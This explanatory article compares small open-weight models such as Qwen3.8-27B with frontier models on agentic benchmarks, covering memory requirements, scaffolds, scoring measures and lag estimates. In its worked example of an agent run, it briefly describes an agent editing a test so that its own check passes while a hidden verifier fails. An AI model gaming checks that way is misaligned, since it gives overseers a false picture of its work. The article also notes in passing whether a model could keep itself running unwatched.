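# Agentic task performance of small open-weight models compared with frontier models

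## What counts as a small model, and what is an agentic task?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Everything it has learned is stored in its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, and anyone whose computer has enough memory can download such an open-weight model and run it at home, offline, without an account or usage fees.

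Developers now train most of these models to take actions as well as answer questions. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or clicking a button, sees the result, and chooses again until it stops. Agents repair software, set up servers, fill in web forms and operate desktop programs. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, generally run in data centres. People who want to keep their data private or their costs down care how much of the frontier models' ability remains in a model that fits on one or two consumer graphics cards. The answer also bears on whether a model could keep itself running with nobody watching.

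Qwen3.8-27B, from the Qwen group at the Chinese company Alibaba, is the recurring example from here on. NVIDIA's model catalogue entry, *Qwen3.8-27B*, lists its release date as 14 August 2026 and its licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model for free. The model has 27 billion parameters, accepts text, images and video, and produces text. According to Qwen, it handles up to 262,144 tokens at once and by default writes out its reasoning before each response, though users can shorten the reasoning or switch it off.

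### Memory sets the boundary

A graphics card works quickly only on what fits in its own memory, and the larger consumer cards have 24 or 32 GB. The weights take up

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, so 27 billion weights take up 54 GB of memory, more than any single consumer graphics card has. People who run models at home therefore quantise them, which means rounding each weight so that it takes fewer bits. At 4 bits each, the same weights take up 13.5 GB.

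Real 4-bit files are bigger than 4 bits per parameter would imply, because they also store scaling factors for each block of weights and often keep the more sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. In *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, bartowski, who uploads compressed models, offers several 4-bit versions of between 15.6 and 18.7 GB. The recommended default is 17.8 GB, or a little over 5 bits per parameter. Unsloth, a company that makes software for local models, puts the memory requirement at 17 to 19 GB in its guide, *Qwen3.8*.

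On top of the weights comes working memory for the context, which is all the text the model has in front of it: instructions, earlier steps, the results of commands. For every token in the context the model keeps some intermediate results (a "key" and a "value" in each attention layer) so that it need not compute them again for each new token. This store is the KV cache, and it grows with every token. Qwen3.8-27B has an economical design in this respect. Of its 64 layers only 16 keep a growing cache, and the other 48 use a form of attention with a memory of fixed size. Each of the 16 layers stores 4 keys and 4 values of 256 numbers, at 2 bytes a number:

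16 layers × 4 heads × 256 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes per token.

That amount is small for one token but becomes large over a long task. The table gives the totals in gigabytes, excluding the smaller amounts that the software needs.

| Qwen3.8-27B | 4-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights by the formula | 13.5 | 27.0 | 54.0 |
| Weights in bartowski's files | 17.8 | 29.1 | 54.7 |
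| Files plus a context of 131,072 tokens | 26.4 | 37.7 | 63.3 |
| Files plus the full 262,144 tokens | 35.0 | 46.3 | 71.8 |

The 4-bit model fits on one 24 GB card with about 6 GB to spare, enough for about 95,000 tokens of context if nothing else uses that memory. A 32 GB card can hold the model with more than half of the advertised context, but not all of it. Two 24 GB cards can just about hold the full context, even with the model at 8 bits. Users can also halve the size of the cache by storing it at 8 bits. 131,072 tokens then take 4.3 GB, so the 4-bit model and that much context fit on a single 24 GB card.

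A "small" model here is an open-weight model that runs on one or two such cards, usually after compression to about 4 bits per parameter. In late 2026 that covers models with roughly 4 to 40 billion parameters. The upper limit is partly a convention. At 5.2 bits per parameter, a 40-billion-parameter model needs 26 GB, which leaves plenty of room for context on two 24 GB cards. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 45 GB, which leaves almost no room for context on those cards, but it would still fit on two 32 GB cards.

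Compression is also blurring the boundary by letting models with more parameters fit on small devices. In November 2026 the American company PrismML released Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B, a version of Qwen3.8-27B in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1. It takes up 5.9 GB and runs on a phone, according to *约 1/9 体积保留 93.7% 编程能力*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

### Why a model that just fits may be useless as an agent

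bartowski's advice for choosing a file is to take one that is 1 or 2 GB smaller than the card's memory. For a chat that is sensible. For Qwen3.8-27B, though, 1 to 2 GB of cache is only 15,000 to 30,000 tokens, and an agent can fill that by reading a few source files.

Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, makes this complaint about another small model, gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI advertised as needing only 16 GB of memory. The weights fit in 16 GB, but Mavrin argues that coding tasks need more. They call for contexts of 128,000 tokens or more and can run past a hundred steps, so the software should keep the cache between steps instead of rebuilding it each time. Mavrin concludes that 16 GB "falls short for agentic use". Mavrin's own runs at the highest reasoning setting often overflowed even a window of 131,072 tokens.

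A user who runs out of card memory can move part of the model into the computer's ordinary memory, at a heavy cost in speed. Or the agent can work with a shorter context and lose sight of its earlier steps. Raschka, in *Using Local Coding Agents*, accordingly puts memory use at long contexts on the checklist for deciding whether a local model suits real work. (How well a small model uses a long context that does fit is a separate matter.)

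### Dense models and mixtures of experts

Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, which means it uses all of its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits many of its layers into parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. This saves computation but hardly any memory, because the next token may need different experts, so the computer must hold all of them.

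A model that reads fewer weights per token can run faster. When one person runs one model, the bottleneck is usually how fast the hardware can read weights from memory, so the maximum speed is memory bandwidth divided by bytes read per token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) plots models this way, assuming 16-bit weights and a bandwidth of 614 GB a second. Qwen3.8-27B must read 54 GB per token, which caps it at about 11 tokens a second. Inkling 2 Mini stores 26.4 billion parameters and uses 3.4 billion of them per token. Because it runs its middle layers three times, it reads the equivalent of 5.4 billion parameters, or 10.8 GB, per token, which caps it at about 57 tokens a second.

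Compression raises both speeds, but the ratio between them matters for an agent. A run that produces 100,000 tokens would take almost two and a half hours at the first speed and half an hour at the second. In *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, Raschka got roughly 40 tokens a second from mixture-of-experts models of about 30 billion parameters on a Mac or a small desktop AI computer, and called that size "a nice sweet spot".

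The same distinction explains why having few active parameters does not make a model small. A larger model in the same family as Qwen3.8-27B has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them per token. Unsloth's most compressed version, at just over 1 bit per parameter, is still 397 GB.

These are the main small models of 2026, with parameters in billions:

| Model | Maker | Stored | Used per token |
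|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba | 27 | 27 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 35 | about 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Google | about 26 | about 4 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 27 | 27 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines Lab | 26.4 | 3.4 |

Inkling 2 Mini, released on 20 November, is the newest. The evidence also includes some slightly older models: gpt-oss-20b (a mixture, from August 2025), Mistral's Devstral Small 2 (dense, 24 billion) and Z.AI's GLM-4.7-Flash (a mixture, 31 billion). People use such models for real but modest work. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that he had used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for six weeks for "small mundane tasks", on a Mac or a machine with a single high-end consumer graphics card.

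### One run of an agent

Suppose a small Python library has a failing test, and a user asks an agent to fix it. A good run might go like this:

1. The model asks to run the tests. The output comes back: one failure, in a function that reads dates. The test expected 4 March and got 3 April.
2. It searches the project for the function's name and gets back a file and a line number.
3. It opens that file around that line. The function reads the month first and the day second, and the test has them the other way round.
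4. It sends an edit that swaps the two.
5. It runs the tests again, and all of them pass.

The model then writes a closing message, and the run ends.

The *model* only produced text here. The program around it, the *scaffold* (many sources call it a harness), did everything else. Mavrin's scaffold, a simple example, turns the conversation so far into tokens, sends them to the model and parses the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, the scaffold executes it in an isolated environment, adds the result to the conversation and repeats the process.

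The *tools* are the available actions, here running a command, searching, opening a file and editing. The *context* is the conversation so far, which by step 5 includes the output of all earlier steps. The *stopping rule* determines when the run ends. Mavrin's scaffold stops when the model sends a final message, the agent reaches its step limit, or the context overflows. It allows up to ten retries if the model makes a malformed tool call. The *trajectory* is the full record of the run.

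The *verifier* is whatever decides whether the attempt succeeded, and its result can differ from the agent's own conclusion. For example, at step 4 the model could have changed the test to expect 3 April. Its own check at step 5 would still have passed, but a separate set of tests that the agent couldn't change would have failed. A verifier can also be another model or the agent's own judgement, which is the weakest of the three but often the only one available outside a benchmark.

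An agentic task is one in which the model has to act, read the result and adapt. The most common setting is a terminal, where the agent types commands and reads text. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines terminal agents by this loop, in which the agent makes progress mainly through commands, textual feedback and an environment whose state persists from one command to the next. For example, a file the agent deletes at step 2 is still gone at step 5.

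Five benchmarks come up again and again:

- In SWE-bench Verified, the agent gets a real bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. There are 500 tasks.
- SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor with longer tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* lists 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, some public and some held back.
- DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 long programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, across 91 repositories, with a hand-written verifier for each, as Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes it. (DeepSWE-Preview, a model from 2025, has nothing to do with it.)
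- Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 jobs for the command line, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the parts of each task: a written instruction, a self-contained software environment, a test suite and a reference solution.
- In OSWorld, the agent operates a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and a script checks the state it leaves behind.

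### Counting successes

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Three measures deal with this in different ways. *pass@1* is the chance of success in one attempt. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

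pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.6, the chance of at least one success in three attempts (pass@3) is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, while the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.6³ = 0.216. pass@k suits tasks where failed attempts don't matter and a trustworthy verifier can pick out a successful one. pass^k is the better measure for a job that has to work every night.

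Independence is a strong assumption, however. An agent that always solves six tasks out of ten and never solves the other four also has a pass@1 of 0.6, but its pass@3 and pass^3 are 0.6 too, because repeated attempts at a task always give the same result. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and independence, so testers have to run each task several times to measure pass@3 and pass^3. Epoch AI's figures for DeepSWE, for instance, are based on four runs of the whole suite, with pass@1 as the share of all scored attempts that pass.

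None of these measures takes account of how long a task is. The *time horizon*, which the research organisation METR devised, does. Testers first record how long skilled people need for each of a range of tasks, from seconds to many hours. They then run the model on the same tasks and fit a falling curve to its success rate:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task and β says how steeply success drops. At t = h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter, and how much shorter depends on β. With β = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes. The time in question is the human's throughout: a model with a one-hour horizon may finish such a task in five minutes, or grind away at it all night on a slow card.

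## How far behind the frontier are small models on agentic work?

On most published scores, the best small models perform about as well as the best models of any size did five to ten months earlier. On one demanding index made up mostly of agent tests, though, Qwen3.8-27B scores 20 points and a leading frontier model scores 57. These findings are compatible because the first gap is in months and the second is in points.

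### Months and points

The gap can be measured in months or in points. The *lag* is the number of months between a frontier model first reaching a score and a small model reaching it. The gap in points is the best frontier score on a test today minus the small model's score on the same test.

In Qwen's own table of Terminal-Bench 2.0 results, Qwen3.6-27B, from April 2026, scores 59.3, the same as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. This puts the small model about five months behind the frontier, or more if another frontier model reached 59.3 earlier. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, each worth about 1.1 points, so a few lucky successes could shift this estimate by a month or more.

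Write F(t) for the best frontier score at date t and S(t) for the best small model's score. Then the lag L and the distance D are defined by

F(t − L) = S(t) and D = F(t) − S(t).

If the frontier score rises by a steady r points a month, a lag of L months produces a gap of D = r × L points. With a five-month lag, the gap is 10 points if the frontier gains 2 points a month and 25 points if it gains 5. Small models can therefore fall further behind in points even if their lag in months stays the same. On an old test where frontier models are already close to the maximum score, they have little left to gain, so small models close the gap in points without shortening their lag.

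The distance matters to someone choosing between a local model and a paid one today. The lag is more useful for guessing when a home computer will be able to do what now requires a data centre. Neither matters much for a fixed job, such as the date-reading bug in the earlier example, once the small model is good enough, because the job doesn't get harder when a better model comes out.

### Epoch AI's estimates

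In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag for models that run on a single RTX 5090, NVIDIA's best gaming card, which cost under $2,500. It came to 6 to 12 months. Epoch published the scores behind the estimate, and the best small models of that summer show how the figure comes about:

| Measure | Best small model | First frontier model at that level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025: 74 | o1, December 2024: 75 | 7 |
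| MMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025: 82 | o1, December 2024: 84 | 7 |
| LMArena rating | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, July 2025: 1,382 | o1, December 2024: 1,398 | 8 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, July 2025: 53 | o3-mini (high), January 2025: 55 | 6 |

None of the four measures agentic work. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams. LMArena ratings come from people voting for the better of two models' answers. The index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, at the time averaged scores on tests made up of questions and short problems. Forgetting instructions at step 60 of a task would not have lowered a model's score on any of these. Epoch also warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

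Epoch AI later estimated that the most capable open-weight models, regardless of size, have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The frontier advances in jumps, so points don't convert into months at a fixed rate.

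The open models at the top of that index are far too big for a consumer card, but Epoch's data also include a small mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which Alibaba hosts as Qwen 3.5 Flash. It came out in February 2026 and has an ECI of 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has 147.3, which makes the lag about ten months. A large open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reached 145.8 in July 2025. So in this case a large open model took about three months to reach the frontier's level, and a small one took seven more. The small model scored about 12 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model also released in February 2026.

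The ten-month figure is rough, because Epoch's confidence interval for the small model runs from 141.0 to 151.4. The bottom of that range is just below the score of o3-mini, from January 2025, and the top is above GPT-5's. The ECI also measures general ability, which isn't enough to tell how well the same model would do as an agent.

### Private and public tests

Anyone can download the questions in a public test, so they can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. With a private test, the organisers keep some or all of the questions secret. If open models do relatively worse on private tests than on public ones, their public scores probably overstate their ability.

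A 2026 analysis looked for this effect in 17 benchmarks, 9 public and 8 private. For most of the benchmarks, the analysts set thresholds at every 5 percentage points and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1, an open model, crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The analysts counted each pair of models only once per benchmark. They also excluded a crossing if some untested model would probably have crossed the threshold first and changed the lag significantly. That left about 110 measurements.

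The best open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and has since grown on both kinds of test. The analysts dated each lag by the release of the open model that closed it, which makes the current figure comparable with older ones. That figure measures how old the frontier that open models have now caught up with is. Open models may take a quite different amount of time to catch up with today's frontier.

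Some of the difference between public and private tests could have other causes. Organisers of private tests often use open models hosted by other companies, rather than the Chinese developers' own servers, to protect their questions. A subtle fault in how such a company runs a model can lower its score. OpenAI also had access to part of one private benchmark, FrontierMath, which could have raised closed models' scores and made the lag look longer than it is. Deciding which crossings to count also required judgement. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of these decisions, and the analysts sometimes overruled it.

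Still, faulty servers alone are unlikely to explain a difference of about four months. Tuning to public tests, deliberate or not, probably contributes. The analysts suspected that the lag is even longer in real work, because closed laboratories get more feedback from paying customers and depend less on benchmark scores, but they called this speculation.

The analysis did not separate small models from large ones, and most of its benchmarks were not agentic. But Epoch specifically warned about benchmark tuning in small models, so they probably do no better than large open ones in this respect. The five-month lag on Terminal-Bench is therefore best treated as a low estimate, since the benchmark is public and Qwen reported its own scores.

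### Three generations of a 27-billion-parameter model

Software benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison over time, because Qwen has released three dense models of the same size within about six months. By Qwen's own figures, they score as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Released | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | February 2026 | 51.2 | |
| Qwen3.6-27B | April 2026 | 53.5 | 13.3 |
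| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 61.7 | 42.2 |

All three models need the same amount of memory for their weights, so the owner of a graphics card could get the improvement without buying new hardware. From Qwen3.6-27B to Qwen3.8-27B, the score rose by 8 points on SWE-bench Pro but by 29 points on DeepSWE, where it more than tripled.

A test is least sensitive near the top and bottom of its scale. Comparing odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, helps check whether that alone explains the disagreement. On SWE-bench Pro the odds rose 40%, from 0.535/0.465 = 1.15 to 0.617/0.383 = 1.61. On DeepSWE they rose almost fivefold, from 0.133/0.867 = 0.15 to 0.422/0.578 = 0.73. If the two benchmarks measured the same ability equally well, the odds should have grown by similar factors, so the gap suggests that an ability that DeepSWE measures improved much more than what SWE-bench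 Pro measures.

DeepSWE's tasks are long, so the newest model may plausibly have become much better at staying on track while improving only a little at ordinary repairs. Or Qwen's training data may have come to resemble DeepSWE's tasks more closely. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro might also lower every model's score on that benchmark.

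For the frontier on the same version of DeepSWE, there is a table from July 2026 by Poolside, a company that makes coding models. It lists 54.0 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 67.0 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Qwen3.8-27B, a month later, was thus 12 points behind the first and 25 behind the second. Its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, would have been 41 and 54 points behind. These are distances between scores from two different companies, which may not have used the same scaffold or settings. The distance to the strongest model of August was probably larger, because Claude Sonnet 5 was not even Anthropic's best model at the time. (Claude Opus 5 had come out in July.)

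Much of the gap on this benchmark closed within one generation of small models. Four months later, Qwen3.6-27B's score of 13.3 was badly out of date as a measure of what small models could do.

### The same model at 52 and at 20

The index from Artificial Analysis seems at first to show the opposite. Here are three moments from 2026:

| Date | Small model | Frontier model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
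| April | Qwen3.5-27B: 42 | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 57 | 15 |
| August | Qwen3.8-27B: 52 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | 11 |
| November | Qwen3.8-27B: 20 | GPT-6 Astra: 57 | 37 |

The April figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). On the company's index, Qwen3.5-27B matched GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the lag was at least six months. Small open models had improved quickly, from a score of 10 for Google's Gemma 3 in March 2025 to 39 for Gemma 4 31B. The best large open model, GLM-5.1, scored 51.

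In April, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5 at medium effort had the same score on the overall index, but their scores on its parts differed widely. On the Agentic Index, which Artificial Analysis calculates from the agentic tests alone, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55 and GPT-5 scored 46. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.5-27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Artificial Analysis links this weakness to size, because models with more parameters can recall more facts and longer reasoning doesn't make up for missing knowledge. The overall index therefore understated how well the small model did as an agent compared with GPT-5.

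In early August, Claude Opus 5 led the index with a score of 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and Qwen3.8-27B entered later that month with 52. By November, Qwen3.8-27B's score had fallen to 20, according to its Artificial Analysis page. The model's weights had not changed, but Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the tests with harder ones.

Frontier models' scores also changed, but by less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 66 for Claude Fable 5.1 at its launch on 1 September. Version 4.2 of the index came out on 4 September, and version 4.3 followed as a separate update. The Code, a newsletter that reproduced the announcement, gives 53 for both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on version 4.3. Later, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* showed 50 and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* showed 57, so the two models went from a tie to a 7-point gap. No formula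 can convert old scores to new ones, because each model's score changes according to how it does on the tests that are added and removed.

Raschka (2026) records the index in a gallery of model designs and keeps scores from different versions of the index in separate fields, because a change in score between versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

The November comparison also mixes two versions of the index. Qwen3.8-27B scored 20 on version 5.0.2, while the tests listed for GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 match version 5.0.1. The known difference is that Terminal-Bench 4.1 replaced Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes the newer test as the same 66 tasks with updated verifiers. The test counts for 10% of the index, so even a 10-point change on it would move the total by only 1 point. The gap is therefore 37 points, give or take a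 few. The gap to the top model was probably at least as large, because in mid-November Artificial Analysis ranked a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, second on the index, behind another company's model.

### Why harder tests separate the models

A short calculation shows how two models can be close on one test and far apart on another without either of them changing. Suppose that the chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability a and the task's difficulty d:

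P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

Give the frontier model an ability of 2 and the small model an ability of 0. Then on three tests of increasing difficulty they score:

| Difficulty | Frontier model | Small model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 88% | 10 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| 4 | 12% | 2% | 10 |

The difference in ability is 2 on every test. It barely shows on the easy test, where both models solve nearly everything, or on the very hard test, where both fail. The small model seems to collapse between the first test and the second, but only because the second test's questions fall in the range where the two models' scores differ.

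Something like this probably accounts for much of the fall from 52 to 20. The old index still included questions that small models could answer well. Qwen3.5-27B already had 86% on GPQA Diamond, which is no longer part of the index. Artificial Analysis lists these tests and weights for version 5.0.1:

| Test | Weight | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Documents for long business projects |
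| FrontierCode | 15% | Changes to open-source software |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific work in a terminal |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual questions |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Technical work in a terminal |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Expert questions |
| CritPt | 10% | Physics research problems |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Office workflows across several apps |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long documents |

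The agentic tests in this list (the two terminal benchmarks, AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and AutomationBench-AA) add up to 60%. They are also long. In AA-Briefcase, for example, an agent can take up to 500 turns per task and must find what it needs in a large collection of emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts.

The scoring is also strict. A task scores zero if the model fails one essential check in FrontierCode or breaks one rule in AutomationBench-AA. GDP.pdf gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion, and its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 each. If a model meets each criterion independently with a probability of 92%, it passes 0.92^13 = 34% of the tasks. At 80%, it passes 5.5%, so a 12-point difference per criterion becomes a sixfold difference in score. GPT-6 Astra led this test in early September with 33.2% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), close to the first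 model's score in this example.

All-or-nothing scoring is a fairer test of an agent that runs unsupervised than of a model whose answers a person checks, because the person can fix the one criterion in 13 that the model missed.

Qwen3.8-27B's score of 20 doesn't mean that it completes 20% of the tasks, because the score includes tests such as AA-Briefcase, which yields an Elo rating. As in chess, this rating comes largely from comparing competitors in pairs. Artificial Analysis converts it to a share of the available points with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000. It fixed GPT-5.5 at medium effort at a rating of 1,000, which contributes 0.25 of the points. On 3 December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the test with 1,811, which would contribute 0.66. No small model was in the top 15, where ratings were 1,653 or higher.

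Qwen3.8-27B's score of 20 at its highest reasoning effort is above the median of 11 for open models of 4 to 40 billion parameters. With reasoning switched off, it drops to 10. Raschka notes that Mistral Large 4, from a line of much larger models, scored 26.0 in early November, with its lowest results in science and coding. GPT-6 Astra scores 43 even at its lowest effort, more than twice Qwen3.8-27B's score at its highest.

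### Newer small models

Two releases from the second half of 2026 perform at about the level of Qwen3.8-27B. On 20 November, Artificial Analysis scored Inkling 2 Mini at 20 on its index, the same as Qwen3.8-27B. Inkling 2 Mini uses far fewer parameters per token, so its advantage is speed.

The other is Nanbeige4.3-33B, a Chinese model with 33 billion parameters. It appears in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, which uses yet another scale, the Progress Index. This scale comes from item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, much as in the formula above. These are the scores of the main entries:

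| Model | Progress Index |
|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 306 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, highest effort | 303 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium effort | 290 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low effort | 283 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | 281 |
| Muse Glimmer | 267 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 263 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 262 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 261 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 254 |

Nanbeige's 3-point lead is too small to show that it is the better model, since Qwen3.8-27B's own score differs by 20 points between low and high effort. The result for K2 Horizon 7B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, is more striking. It matches Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, with about a quarter as many parameters, and scores higher than Gemma 4 31B, an April model more than four times its size. Its weights would take about 3.5 GB at 4 bits.

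A scale of this kind could in principle solve the problem of changing index versions. If the method can estimate how hard each test is, models that took different tests can have comparable scores. But it still combines all kinds of ability into one number, so a model that is weak at facts and strong at tool use can get the same score as one with the opposite profile.

### No time horizon yet

METR's time horizon would be the most direct measure of performance on long agentic tasks, but METR does not appear to have published one for any current small model. The nearest available case is Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters, released in November 2025. Its 50% horizon was just under an hour and its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, roughly the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. That lag of about eight months is in line with the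 other private tests, but Kimi K2 Thinking is about 37 times the size of Qwen3.8-27B.

A small model's lag behind the frontier can give a rough estimate of its horizon. If the frontier's horizon doubles every m months, a model L months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(L/m). Suppose the doubling time is four months and the best models can handle 16-hour tasks. A model eight months behind would then have a horizon one quarter as long, or 4 hours, and a model twelve months behind would have a horizon one eighth as long, or 2 hours.

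This is only a calculation, and it assumes that small models are as far behind on METR's tasks as they are on other benchmarks. It also covers only the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is more useful for work that has to succeed most of the time, but it can't be derived from a lag calculated from average benchmark scores.

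## How do small models do at terminal, system administration and set-up tasks?

Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), an independent run of 76 combinations of model and scaffold, reports scores of 58.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and 87.6% for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Qwen solved 52 of the benchmark's 89 command-line tasks, and Claude solved 78. The gap is probably wider on newer versions of Terminal-Bench, which have harder tasks. The gap narrows a great deal when a larger model does the planning and the small one only runs commands and reports the results.

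### How a Terminal-Bench task works

Each task takes place in a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer with its own files and programs. When the agent declares the job finished or runs out of time, tests that it hasn't seen check only the final state of the container, not the steps the agent took.

One of the published tasks is to train a fastText model (a small, fast text classifier) on a folder of Yelp reviews. The file must be smaller than 150 MB, reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on a private set of similar reviews, and end up at /app/model.bin. A good run might go like this:

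1. The agent looks at the data to find out how the files store reviews and ratings.
2. It installs fastText if necessary and converts the reviews to the format that the program expects.
3. It sets some reviews aside, because it can't see the private ones and needs its own way to estimate accuracy.
4. It trains a model and checks both the accuracy and the file size.
5. If the file is too big, it trains again with a smaller vocabulary, then repeats the accuracy check, since shrinking a model can make it worse.
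6. It saves the result under the required name and makes sure that the file loads.

No single step is hard for someone who knows the tools. But Vals AI gives credit only if every test passes, so an accurate model still scores zero if it is too large, at 160 MB, or saved in the wrong folder.

The time limit is a particular problem for small models. Qwen3.8-27B took almost 15 minutes per task in these runs, compared with a little over 6 for Claude Opus 5.5. It also used about four times as many tokens (1.12 million against 270,000). On a home graphics card that generates text more slowly than the server in these tests, it would run out of time more often and score lower.

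Nor was it cheaper at the prices Vals AI recorded. An attempt cost $0.68 with Qwen3.8-27B and $0.50 with Claude Opus 5.5. Dividing by the success rates gives $1.16 and $0.57 per solved task. (Someone who runs the small model at home pays for electricity and hardware instead.)

### Scores on versions 2.0 and 2.1

Versions 2.0 and 2.1 both have 89 tasks, but the makers changed 28 of them for 2.1, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. Snorkel AI describes one task whose instructions asked for a database query in PostgreSQL while the tests were written for Spark SQL, a different dialect, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Another eight tasks had too little time, memory or processing power for valid solutions to finish consistently.

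These are the main scores, in per cent. The first two columns of figures come from Qwen and the last from Vals AI:

| Model | 2.0 (Qwen) | 2.1 (Qwen) | 2.1 (Vals AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.9 | | |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 51.5 | | |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59.3 | 63.4 | |
| Muse Glimmer | | 51.7 | |
| Qwen3.8-27B | | 73.0 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 78.2 | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | | | 68.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | | 87.6 |

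By Qwen's figures, Qwen3.8-27B is only 5 points behind Claude Opus 4.6. In Vals AI's tests, it is 10 points behind Opus 4.6's successor and 29 behind the leader. The gap is wider partly because frontier models have improved, but also because Vals AI measured a much lower score for Qwen3.8-27B. Vals AI's scores for frontier models look sound, because five of them are within 3 points of the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard's scores for the same models with the same scaffold, Terminus 2.

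There is a similar discrepancy on version 2.0. AI-Radar's *Qwen Models Challenge Giants on Terminal-Bench 2.0* reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 24.6 on the public leaderboard with a scaffold called little-coder, less than half of the 51.5 in Qwen's table. (Why developers' figures come out higher is a question for later.)

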